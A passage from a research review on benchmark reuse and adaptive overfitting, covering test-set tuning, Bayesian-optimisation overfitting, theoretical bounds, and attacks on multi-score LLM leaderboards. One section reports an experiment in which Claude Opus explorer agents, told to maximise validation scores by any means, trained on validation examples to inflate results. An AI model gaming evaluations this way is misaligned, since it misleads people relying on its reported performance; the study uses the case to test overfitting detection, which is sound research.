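The average gap was between half and one standard error on every dataset. If the 30 configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. The actual inflation was a quarter to a half of that, partly because one configuration was often the best on both halves. In at least 90% of the runs with no gap, both rules had picked the same configuration.

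These datasets differ in more than size, so the table alone doesn't prove that small test sets cause larger gaps. Fregonara and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by scoring their trained CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a 2,000-image remake of the CIFAR-10 test set. Models picked on validation data averaged 86.16% and models picked on CIFAR-10 test data averaged 86.12%, so the advantage of test tuning disappeared on new images. When they picked models by CIFAR-10.1 score instead, the average rose to 86.55%.

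That is 0.39 points above the validation-tuned models, about three times the gap on the original test halves, although the pool of trained networks was the same. The gap is again about half a standard error. Some of this gain may be real, because CIFAR-10.1 has a slightly different distribution, which may suit some configurations better.

Fregonara and colleagues found a statistically significant gap for all 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, but their statistical test made this almost inevitable. They counted a run as a win if test tuning scored higher and as half a win if the scores were equal, then tested whether the win rate exceeded 50%. Since test tuning can't score lower, the result is significant as long as the two rules give different scores often enough.

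For 35 of the 40 combinations, the gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of validation-tuned accuracy. The exceptions were four models on MRPC and one on RTE. That standard deviation was about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on MRPC. The paper therefore describes the inflation as comparable to ordinary experimental noise.

This comparison understates how much the inflation matters. Each run used a new test half, and the standard deviations are close to the standard errors in the table, so most of the noise probably comes from which examples were in the test half. Much of that noise cancels when researchers compare methods on the same examples, but the inflation doesn't cancel if they tune only one of the methods on the test set. Averaging over more runs would also reduce the noise but not the inflation.

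To see whether 30 configurations were too few, the researchers reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples. The gap was zero in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 before. They conclude that the small number of configurations doesn't explain why the rules agree so often. But using more configurations should make agreement rarer, while using more test examples should make it more common, so the two effects may have offset each other.

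### Rankings when only one method tunes on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues also ranked the eight architectures under each rule. The rankings were identical on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. MRPC and CoLA each had one swap between neighbours, whose validation-tuned scores were at most 0.3 points apart, but first place never changed. The researchers conclude that test tuning is fairly benign if everyone does it, and they encourage authors to report it openly. However, each score is an average over 30 runs, so these rankings are more stable than rankings based on a single run of each model.

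The condition that everyone does it is essential. These are the top four models on MRPC:

| Model | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-small | 86.23% | 87.22% |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.96% | 87.13% |
| XLNet-base | 84.78% | 85.83% |
| ALBERT-base | 84.30% | 85.65% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order. But if only the RoBERTa team tuned on test data, its 87.13% would beat DeBERTa's 86.23% by 0.9 points, although RoBERTa is 0.27 points behind when both teams use validation data. ALBERT could overtake XLNet in the same way. Across the five datasets, 18 of the 35 models not already in first place would each move up at least one place if only that model's developers tuned on the test set. On MNIST-1D, the third-best network would come first. On CIFAR-10, where the gaps are tiny, only one of seven models would move up.

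Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found this kind of unequal tuning in their own work. They had compared Orcetra, their program that automatically searches for a good model for a table of data, with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon. Orcetra tried dozens of candidate models, scored each on the test set and reported the best score, while the other two chose their models using only training data. Orcetra also ran for a median of 120 seconds under a nominal 60-second limit, compared with 70 and 62 seconds for the other two.

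After Zhang and Zhao corrected both problems, Orcetra's share of wins on the datasets they reran fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what one of three equally good programs would get. Selection on the test set accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. Selection inflated accuracy more as the number of candidates grew, but by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of a standard bound for independent errors. This still changed the winner on about one dataset in twenty.

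### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Random search ignores earlier scores, so the 30 configurations in each run could have been listed in advance, and only the final choice among them depends on test results. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak form of adaptivity and that other methods could produce larger gaps. Their experiment also covers one search at a time, so it doesn't measure the inflation that can build up when many groups share a benchmark for years.

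Bayesian optimisation is closer to how a researcher builds on her best result. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses the model to choose the next configuration, and updates the model after each trial. Studies of this method usually tune on a validation set and then use untouched test data to measure how much the validation score is inflated, so the validation set stands in for the reused test set.

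Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) warned in *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization* that improvements on the validation set may not carry over to the test set. When they tuned an elastic net, a type of linear model, test performance sometimes fell while validation performance was still improving.

In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn separate two sources of inflated validation scores. Selection bias inflates the score of the best-scoring configuration under any search method, but Bayesian optimisation may also steer later trials towards configurations that happen to suit the validation set. They compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 datasets, with 250 trials per search and 100 repetitions. To detect steering, they averaged the difference between validation and test scores over all the configurations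 tried at a given point in the search, not just the best-scoring ones.

With random search, this average should stay near zero. With Bayesian optimisation, it rose significantly during the search on 41 of 48 classification datasets but only 3 of 16 regression datasets. On one dataset with 500 validation examples, the last configurations tried scored about 0.8 points too high on average, and the one selected scored 2.2 points too high.

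Steering the search made less difference to inflation when there was little data. With 100 validation examples, the winning score from Bayesian optimisation was only 1.1 times as inflated as the one from random search, so by this measure random search was enough to reveal most of the inflation. With 5,000 examples it was 3.3 times as inflated, because the inflation from random search shrinks faster as the validation set grows. Bayesian optimisation found better models overall, despite its more inflated scores.

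The inflation also depends on the number of trials. For the bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 30-trial searches on four small language models. The average inflation was about 0.2 points on a task with 8,980 validation examples and 0.9 points on one with 1,257. It levelled off in later trials with random search but was still growing at the end with a Bayesian method.

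An inflated score does less harm if the search still picks a good model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed published searches to see how often further tuning replaced a better model with a worse one. Among searches that had at some point improved measurably on their starting model, about 60% ended with no such loss. About 10% ended with a model worse than their starting model. In a more detailed analysis, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of a loss. Compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation made losses slightly more common but about a quarter smaller.

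A stronger search can do worse than a weak one when there is little real improvement to find. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, searched for small changes to a language model's weights that would make it better at reasoning tasks. Each search tried 200 altered models and scored them on a small selection set. These are the results on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

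| Model | Selection questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58.0% | 41.0% |
| Best from random search | 61.8% | 42.2% |
| Best from Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 40.4% |

The test questions are evidently harder, since the unaltered model scores 17 points lower on them. Bayesian optimisation gained almost six points on the selection questions and nothing on the test questions. Random search gained less on the selection questions but scored higher than Bayesian optimisation on the test questions.

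On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Cendra and colleagues scored all 200 candidates from one run on further questions. Higher selection scores went with better models up to a score of about 80%. Beyond that, selection scores rose to 88% while accuracy on other questions from the same pool stayed near 79%. With 200 selection questions, an excess of eight points is nearly three standard errors, which is about what chance would produce for the best of 200 equally good models with independent errors. Fregonara and colleagues ran random search over 30 configurations and found an average inflation of less than one standard error on every dataset they tested. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 selection questions instead of 200, the test accuracy of both their worst and best runs rose by about 2.5 points.

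## Why heavily used benchmarks overfit so little

Large test sets only partly explain why CIFAR-10, ImageNet and most Kaggle contests show so little adaptive overfitting. The majority-vote attack works on a test set of any size with enough queries, and researchers have queried the most popular test sets heavily for years. Some other factor must also keep ordinary research far from this worst case.

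There are four main explanations: models make the same mistakes, tasks with many classes reveal little per query, researchers respond only to clear or recent results, and good methods have short descriptions. More than one can be true. Each depends on a condition that interpretability methods may not meet.

### Similar models make the same mistakes

If two classifiers get the same test examples right and wrong, they get the same score, and testing the second one reveals nothing new about the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) defines the similarity of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random example. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 0.85. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have averaged 0.62. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on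 4.7%.

The researcher with twenty equally good settings and 400 test examples shows what this is worth. If every pair of her settings has similarity η, the score of the best one is too high by about

$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{2n}}$$

on average, where 1.87 is the expected maximum of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 80% accuracy, independent mistakes give a similarity of 68%.

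| Similarity | Expected inflation | Independent settings with the same inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 3.7 points | 20 |
| 85% | 2.6 points | about 6 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 2 or 3 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | fewer than 2 |

So twenty queries can count as two or three, but only if the settings agree very closely. In this example, the average similarity on ImageNet would remove less than a third of the inflation.

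The general bound refines the union bound, which ignores any overlap between the methods' errors. If one method's score is accurate, a very similar method's score probably is too, so the second method adds little to the total chance of a misleading score. Mania and colleagues prove that for k methods chosen in advance,

$$\Pr\left(\max_i |A_S - A_D| \ge \alpha\right) \le 2N_\eta\, e^{-n\alpha^2/2} + 2k\, e^{-\frac{n\alpha}{4}\ln\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{4(1-\eta)}\right)}$$

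Here N_η is the number of representatives needed for every method to have similarity of at least η both to a representative that is no more accurate than it and to one that is no less accurate. The first term counts only the representatives, while the second counts every method but becomes tiny as η approaches 1.

This formula is too loose to be useful for ImageNet, so they calculated the probabilities numerically instead. The ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models to be tested on 50,000 images with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. A similarity of 0.85 between models raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent.

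When researchers adapt to their results, the tree of methods they might try soon exceeds that number. It passes 100 million by a researcher's 27th query, even if each answer is only yes or no. Mania and colleagues prove an adaptive version of their bound, but it requires the whole tree, including methods nobody ever built, to have a small enough set of representatives. Measurements on published models can't show that the tree meets this requirement.

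Their closest evidence on adaptive search comes from a program that looks for good network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty random designs from its search had an average accuracy of 96.8%. Pairs of these designs had an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with about 93.8% if their mistakes were independent. Because of this similarity, researchers could safely test about ten times as many models.

This protection extends to interpretability suites only if the methods succeed and fail on the same test items. That is plausible for similar settings of one method, such as two SAEs that differ slightly in sparsity, but less so for methods built on different ideas. Faithfulness has no right and wrong answers, so what matters there is how strongly two methods' results correlate across sentences.

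Similarity does not protect against reseed noise, since even identical SAEs get different scores with different seeds. Mania and colleagues measured only image classifiers and left open whether models for other classification tasks are as similar.

### Many classes reveal less per query

Attacks like the majority vote exploit chance differences between the scores of random labellings. With two classes and 50,000 images, a random labelling gets 25,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 112. With 1,000 classes, it gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the attacker has much smaller differences to exploit.

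Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved a limit on what any attacker can gain if she starts with no knowledge of the labels. With m equally likely classes, k queries can raise the score above 1/m by at most about

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Their own efficient attack fell short of this limit. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found one that reaches it, up to logarithmic factors.

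With a single query, their attacker submits "class 1" for every example. If the score is at least 1/m, she keeps that answer. Otherwise, she switches to "class 2" for every example. With more queries, she splits the examples into groups and uses a similar method in each. She can plan every query in advance because only her final submission depends on the scores.

By this formula, inflating a score by 3 points on 50,000 examples takes about 90 queries with two classes, 450 with ten and 1,500 with a thousand. More classes therefore make overfitting harder, but the benefit levels off once the k/n term becomes the larger one.

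A real attacker also knows something about the labels. Feldman and colleagues gave their attacker the outputs of a standard ImageNet network with 75.1% accuracy and allowed 5,200 queries. Using the network's probabilities only as a starting point raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points. Restricting the attack to the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points. The gain rose to 3.0 points when the attack was also limited to the network's top two guesses for each image. This last restriction cut the choice from a thousand classes to two, and one of the two is correct for 85.3% of all test images.

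This explanation is the weakest of the four for ordinary research. The standard error of a score does not depend on the number of classes, so a researcher who picks the best of twenty settings with 80% accuracy gets the same inflation with a thousand classes as with two, if the settings are equally similar. Having many classes does make it hard to reconstruct the labels, but few honest researchers try to do that. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, also doubt that a result about an unnatural distribution explains much about ImageNet.

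Interpretability suites would get even this limited protection only if their tasks had many plausible answers per item and were scored by counting correct answers. A probe for a yes-or-no property has two classes, which gives the least protection. MIB's sentences about Mary and John also offer a choice between two names, and their score is continuous, so these bounds do not directly apply to it. Feldman and colleagues tested their attacks only on simulated labels and ImageNet.

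### Clear improvements and short memories

As Blum and Hardt suggested, researchers who check only whether a new method clearly beats the old one may get the Ladder's protection without knowing it. The amount of protection depends on what counts as clear. If two equally good methods have a similarity of 95%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.2 points on 10,000 examples and 3.2 points on 50. With 50 examples, researchers who accept only clear improvements would have to ignore most of the gains people usually publish.

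*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models researchers whose memory of old results fades. Each researcher has a state of knowledge that she updates after each score, and she chooses her next method from that state alone. The paper calls her progressive if each update multiplies the difference between any two earlier states by at most λ, a number below 1. With λ = 0.9, an old result has at most about a tenth of its original influence after 22 more queries.

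For t queries that each return one score, the error is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\lambda)\log t}{n}}, \qquad K(\lambda) \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}{\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}}$$

compared with √(t/n) for a researcher with a perfect memory. K acts as the length of her memory. Apart from constants, it is 1 for λ = 0.5, 22 for λ = 0.9 and 458 for λ = 0.99. Someone with λ = 0.9 could therefore make thousands of queries and overfit only about as much as a perfect rememberer does after a few hundred.

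Zrnic and Hardt also prove a bound for analysts with the opposite habit, who give the most weight to early results and less and less to later ones. The bound requires the organiser to add noise to the scores, which public leaderboards rarely do.

Zrnic and Hardt show that a researcher who looks only at her last few methods and their scores can still overfit as badly as one who remembers everything, because a method can carry old results inside it. For example, a new network may inherit a learning rate that someone chose years ago because it scored well on the same test set. Forgetting old scores therefore helps only if their influence also fades from the methods, and in machine learning that influence often grows because people copy each other's code.

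The bound also assumes that the researcher's state has limited precision. Without that assumption, even a faint trace of an old result can encode all of it. Zrnic and Hardt defend the assumption by pointing out that people usually read only the first few digits of a result.

Arora and Zhang call the fading-memory idea interesting but seemingly untestable, and object that it gives no guidance on how to avoid or detect overfitting. The idea may be more testable than they suggest, since one could in principle trace which design choices in new methods come from old results, but Zrnic and Hardt did not estimate λ for any real researcher.

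This explanation would cover interpretability suites only if their users ignored gains within the noise and if old choices of layer, dictionary size or training recipe stopped affecting new methods. These suites also generally weaken the explanation by reporting several scores at once.

### Methods with short descriptions

The remaining explanation does not depend on how researchers behave, only on what they end up with. Suppose that b bits are enough to specify a method. There are only 2^b such descriptions, and someone could have listed them all before collecting the test set. The union bound then covers the winning method however the researcher found it. Putting 2^b in place of the number of methods in the formula from Hoeffding's inequality gives

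$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

where β is again the tolerable chance of failure. The error now depends on the length of the description, and the number of queries has disappeared.

Neural networks seem hard to describe briefly because they have millions of weights. Arora and Zhang address this problem by imagining a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created. The referee has the training data and knows everything that people knew at that moment, but nothing learned since. A description is long enough if it lets the referee train a network that performs as well as the original. It can leave out the weights because the referee will train new ones from a random start.

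Techniques that predate the test set can be described briefly to this referee. "Momentum 0.9" needs no explanation, because researchers knew the technique before the ImageNet test set existed. Batch normalisation, a method for rescaling activations during training, came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on that test set. The description therefore has to include its formula, which takes about 100 bits.

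Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, an ImageNet network from 2015. It takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they count the English words and whether the referee already knows AlexNet. The network's measured error, the share of images whose correct class was not among its top five predictions, was 4.49%. A sharper version of the bound, which uses the fact that this error is low, puts the true error at no more than 7.39% with the shortest description and 9.49% with the longest.

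So reuse can't have inflated this network's score by more than about 3 to 5 points, however many models researchers tried. That bound rules out a collapse, but it is larger than many differences between published models. For example, DenseNet-264, the other network examined, has an error only 0.8 points higher.

A short description also doesn't prevent overfitting on a small test set. A choice among twenty settings takes less than five bits to describe, but it inflated the score by 3.7 points on 400 examples.

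### Reproducing an agent's result from 32 tokens

An AI agent, unlike a human researcher, starts every session without memories of the last one. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this to test the description-length explanation directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

1. An explorer agent tries to build the best model it can for a task. It trains on the training data and sees a validation score for each attempt, for up to several hundred attempts.
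2. Each time it sets a new best score, a second agent reads its records and compresses the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A fresh agent gets the prompt and the training data, but no validation data, code or records. It trains a model from the prompt.
4. The experimenters score that model on the validation set. The attempt passes if its score is no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms.

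All the agents were copies of Claude Opus. The table shows how many of the explorer's successive best models a fresh agent could reproduce from 32 tokens.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression | Classify synthetic data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a sentence | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
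| CIFAR-10 | Classify images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | Classify images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

That is 38 of 41, and 64 tokens gave the same total. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, but fresh agents matched it from 16 tokens. They did clearly worse at 8 tokens, when details such as the batch size were left out. The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on separate holdout data for all eight datasets.

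The 5% threshold is lenient. On SST-2, agents with an empty prompt reached 91.1%, and one of the study's explorers finished at 94.3%. The empty prompt would have passed against that score, so four passes out of four on SST-2 are weak evidence. The 32-token limit also guarantees little on its own. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

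A bigger limitation is that Claude, unlike Rip van Winkle, knows which network designs became popular over years of competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the 32 tokens measure only what the explorer learned in one run. For most of the datasets, the holdout data can't reveal older overfitting by the field, because the experimenters split the standard evaluation data in half to make the validation and holdout sets. If the designs researchers favour suit that data too well, scores on both halves will be equally inflated. Bertran and colleagues discuss the related risk that the agent memorised test data, and recommend repeating the experiment on datasets newer than the model.

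### Overfitting that failed to reproduce

If the explanation is right, a result that depends on quirks of the validation set should not survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and gave them the validation examples themselves. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

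The agents overfitted by training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so as a test for overfitting, failure to reproduce had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

This is a good test for cheating, but it reveals little about adaptive overfitting, where researchers see only scores. Training on the answers puts thousands of labels into a model, far too many to fit into 128 tokens, but a lucky hyperparameter fits easily. If a learning rate of 0.003 happens to suit the validation set, the prompt can include it, and the fresh agent's model may get the same lucky boost because the experimenters score it on the same validation examples. There is little luck of this kind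 to pass on with 5,000 examples, but there could be plenty with 50, and the result would still reproduce.

### One bit per query

In the other half of the study, the explorer received only a single bit of feedback, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The exact scores apparently mattered little to the search, which fits the idea that researchers mostly need to know what worked.

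It does not test whether researchers ignore small gains, though, because any improvement counted, however slight. The explorers who saw full scores did not overfit noticeably either, so the restriction does not explain the lack of overfitting.

One-bit feedback also gives a direct guarantee for the explorer's own models. The experimenters allowed at most 50 queries and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the history of the j-th improvement depends only on which of the 49 later queries produced the other j − 1. There are

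$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

possible histories, from 1 for the first improvement to about 14 million for the seventh. The union bound over them gives an error of at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

where δ_j is a 5% chance of failure divided by seven.

| Validation examples | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
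| 50 | ±24 points | ±47 points |

With a hundredth of the examples, the interval is ten times as wide. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter interval for accuracies far from 50%, but it is still wide for a small test set. If the seventh improvement scored 47 out of 50, or 94%, the tighter interval would guarantee only that its true accuracy is above about 51%. These are worst-case limits, and typical inflation is much smaller. On the five classification datasets, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

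The description-length explanation carries over to interpretability suites only if a researcher could briefly specify a winning method to someone who knows nothing learned from the suite. Many SAEs probably qualify, since their architecture, layer, dictionary size and sparsity setting fit into a few dozen tokens. A circuit qualifies if an algorithm finds it from separate training examples, because then the researcher only has to describe the algorithm.

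If someone edits a circuit by hand while watching its score, the circuit's description has to list its connections. Specifying 100 connections out of 10,000 takes about 800 bits. That is within the range of description lengths for ResNet-152, but ResNet-152 was scored on 50,000 test images, which limited how much it could overfit. Neither Arora and Zhang nor Bertran and colleagues measured description lengths for interpretability methods.

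## Benchmarks that report several scores at once

On a benchmark with one score, only a few methods can beat the previous best by a clear margin, so researchers who ignore small gains learn little about the test set. If a benchmark reports eight scores, a method can be the best on one and mediocre on the others. Many more methods then count as a new best, and researchers can learn something about the test set from each one.

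Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how much this weakens the protection and found that, in the worst case, a modest number of criteria removes it completely. They also attacked four language model benchmarks and produced many false winners, but left open how often the problem occurs in ordinary research.

### Three models, three records

Suppose three models are evaluated one after another on a benchmark with two tasks. The table shows their error rates, so lower is better. Allouah and Duchi call a model's list of errors its profile.

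| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On a leaderboard that weights the tasks equally, the second model sets a record and the third does not. Under the Ladder, the third model's developer would see only the old best score. But for a user who cares only about task 2, the third model beats both earlier ones by at least 0.3. If users may choose their own weights, every model in the table is the best so far under some choice of weights when it is submitted.

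### How the required test size grows

Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that reveals as little as possible. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user names a weighting w, a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The organiser replies with an estimate of the lowest weighted error of any model so far:

$$V_t(w) = \min_{s \le t} \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j R_j(f_s)$$

Here d is the number of criteria and R_j(f_s) is the expected error of model f_s on criterion j. Let n* be the smallest test set that keeps all k replies accurate, however the developer and user react to earlier replies. For a fixed, small enough error and chance of failure,

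$$n_\star = \begin{cases} \Theta_d(\log k) & \text{for any fixed } d \\ \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{when } d \ge C \log k \end{cases}$$

The symbol Θ means "grows in proportion to", and the subscript d means that the proportion depends on the number of criteria. C is a constant.

With a fixed number of criteria, a leaderboard that takes k adaptive submissions needs about as little test data as one that tests k methods chosen in advance, and that amount grows with log k. As the number of criteria rises, the required test size grows exponentially until it reaches the amount needed to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries, which grows with √k. This happens once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million raises log k by half but √k tenfold.

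The proof doesn't give a useful value for C, so we can't use it to tell whether eight criteria count as few or many. But the negative half of the result also applies to benchmarks that publish every score, because anyone can compute the weighted replies from those scores.

### Frontier capacity

The quantity behind the theorem is what Allouah and Duchi call frontier capacity. It is the length of the longest sequence of profiles b₁, b₂, … in which each new profile beats all earlier ones by a margin γ under some allowed weighting. For every profile b_t after the first, there must be a weighting w_t with

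$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{t,j}\,(b_{s,j} - b_{t,j}) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for all } s < t$$

The three models above form such a sequence with a margin of 0.1.

The capacity depends heavily on which weightings users may choose. With a margin of 1/48, or about two points, a single fixed weighting allows at most 49 profiles. If there are 36 criteria and users may look at only one at a time, the limit is 1,729. If they may blend the criteria freely, the capacity is at least 4,096, because Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of that length, and it grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

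A long sequence lets an analyst use the leaderboard to answer questions it was never meant to answer. Suppose she wants to know μ, the average over the whole distribution of some quantity between −1 and 1. She does the following:

1. Before seeing any replies, she prepares a sequence of profiles and the weighting under which each one wins.
2. She submits a model whose errors follow the next profile in the sequence, but with a small multiple of μ, say ρμ, added to every error.
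3. She asks for the best value under that profile's weighting. The added amount is smaller than the margin, so her new model wins, and the reply is a number she already knows plus ρμ.
4. She subtracts the known number, divides by ρ to get μ, and uses the answer to choose her next question.

With ρ = γ/4, a reply accurate to within ε lets her compute μ to within 4ε/γ. For a margin of γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, she learns μ to within 0.04. She can repeat this until she runs out of submissions or profiles. The leaderboard therefore needs at least as much data as it takes to answer that many adaptive queries, and this amount grows with the square root of the number of queries.

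Allouah and Duchi prove a similar limit for a leaderboard that hides the scores and names only an approximately best model. The analyst submits one model that encodes the unknown μ and another that encodes a threshold she chose. She learns from the winner's name which is larger, and can find μ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

They also simulated an attack of this kind with 2,000 test examples, 4,096 submissions and predictors that guess at random. The leaderboard's 90th-percentile error was more than four times as large when the weighting changed from round to round as when it stayed fixed.

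An organiser can defend against this with the Frontier Ladder, Allouah and Duchi's version of the Ladder. It keeps a new profile only if the profile improves the best value by a margin under some allowed weighting, and it adds noise to each profile it keeps. This achieves the log k growth for a fixed number of criteria, but the constants can be very large, and Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler mechanisms could work at realistic test sizes.

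### The attack on four language model benchmarks

The submissions in the proof are artificial, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked real benchmark data. They took archived results from HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which score language models on five to ten categories of task. They used some questions to plan the attack and split the rest into a reused test set and a held-out set.

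The attacker picks two good models that tend to fail on different questions. She then submits thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. She can compute each router's score from the archived results, so she never has to run a model.

She sees one of two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard publishes a router's overall score only if it sets a new record. With task-level feedback, it publishes a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Her last router takes a majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack, sending each question to the model that most of the successful published routers chose.

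The table shows results from 250 trials, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others. The gap is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best held-out score so far. A false winner is a final router that beats or ties all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Reused questions | Gap, task-level | Gap, single score | False winners, task-level | False winners, single score |
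|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The difference comes from how many routers the leaderboard publishes. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw results for about 1,018 random routers with task-level feedback and about two with single-score feedback. On HELM Lite, which has ten tasks, she saw nearly 13,000 with task-level feedback and almost none with single-score feedback.

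The gaps are not all due to the attack. On HELM Lite, the attacker had practically nothing to combine with single-score feedback, yet the gap was still 2.00 points, probably because of chance differences between the reused and held-out questions. The false-winner rates also depend on the competing models. The attacker started from two strong models, so a few points of inflation were often enough for first place, and the Open LLM data included only seven real models. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

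Requiring a minimum improvement before publishing a result reduces false winners, but less so when a benchmark reports several scores. Allouah and Duchi tested this on HELM Capabilities by publishing a router only if it beat every earlier submission by more than half a point. The router had to do this in the overall score when feedback was a single score, or under at least one weighting of the tasks when feedback was task-level. The false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with task-level feedback. Larger margins lowered the rate further but also hid real improvements.

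This is a deliberate attack that uses 10 to 31 submissions per test question, and developers trying to improve a model would not build a random router. It shows that benchmarks with several scores are vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary developers overfit to them.

### Choosing which metric to lead with

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench*, a suite of eight metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compute two of the metrics at six settings each and a third at three settings, so each SAE gets twenty numbers. They also train each type of SAE at six levels of sparsity, so each type gets 120 numbers at each dictionary size. They argue against combining the metrics into a single score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

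The choice of metric can decide which method ranks first. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of detail, did best on five of the eight metrics, especially at the usual levels of sparsity. But they were worse than two other designs at reconstructing the model's activations. A researcher could truthfully present them as the best design or as a mediocre one, depending on which metrics they reported.

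Researchers who propose new methods use this freedom in different ways. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) leads with reconstruction, unused dictionary directions and stability across random seeds. Its main comparison on practical tasks uses one SAEBench metric, spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether deleting a few directions removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. On one of the two language models tested, standard training did slightly better when the SAE used about 110 directions or fewer per input, and the new method did better above that. The paper reports both results, but a researcher who reported only one level of sparsity could have chosen one that favored either method.

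Leaving metrics out can be reasonable. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports five SAEBench metrics, partly because its authors consider them robust for small models. *AbsTopK* (2025) omits the automated interpretability score because other researchers have questioned its reliability. Neither choice is evidence of misconduct, but a reader usually can't tell whether authors chose their metrics before or after seeing the results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) counts it as selective reporting when researchers assess two performance measures and publish only one. The problem also arises outside interpretability. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) compared drug-screening models and found that the winner depended on the summary statistic.

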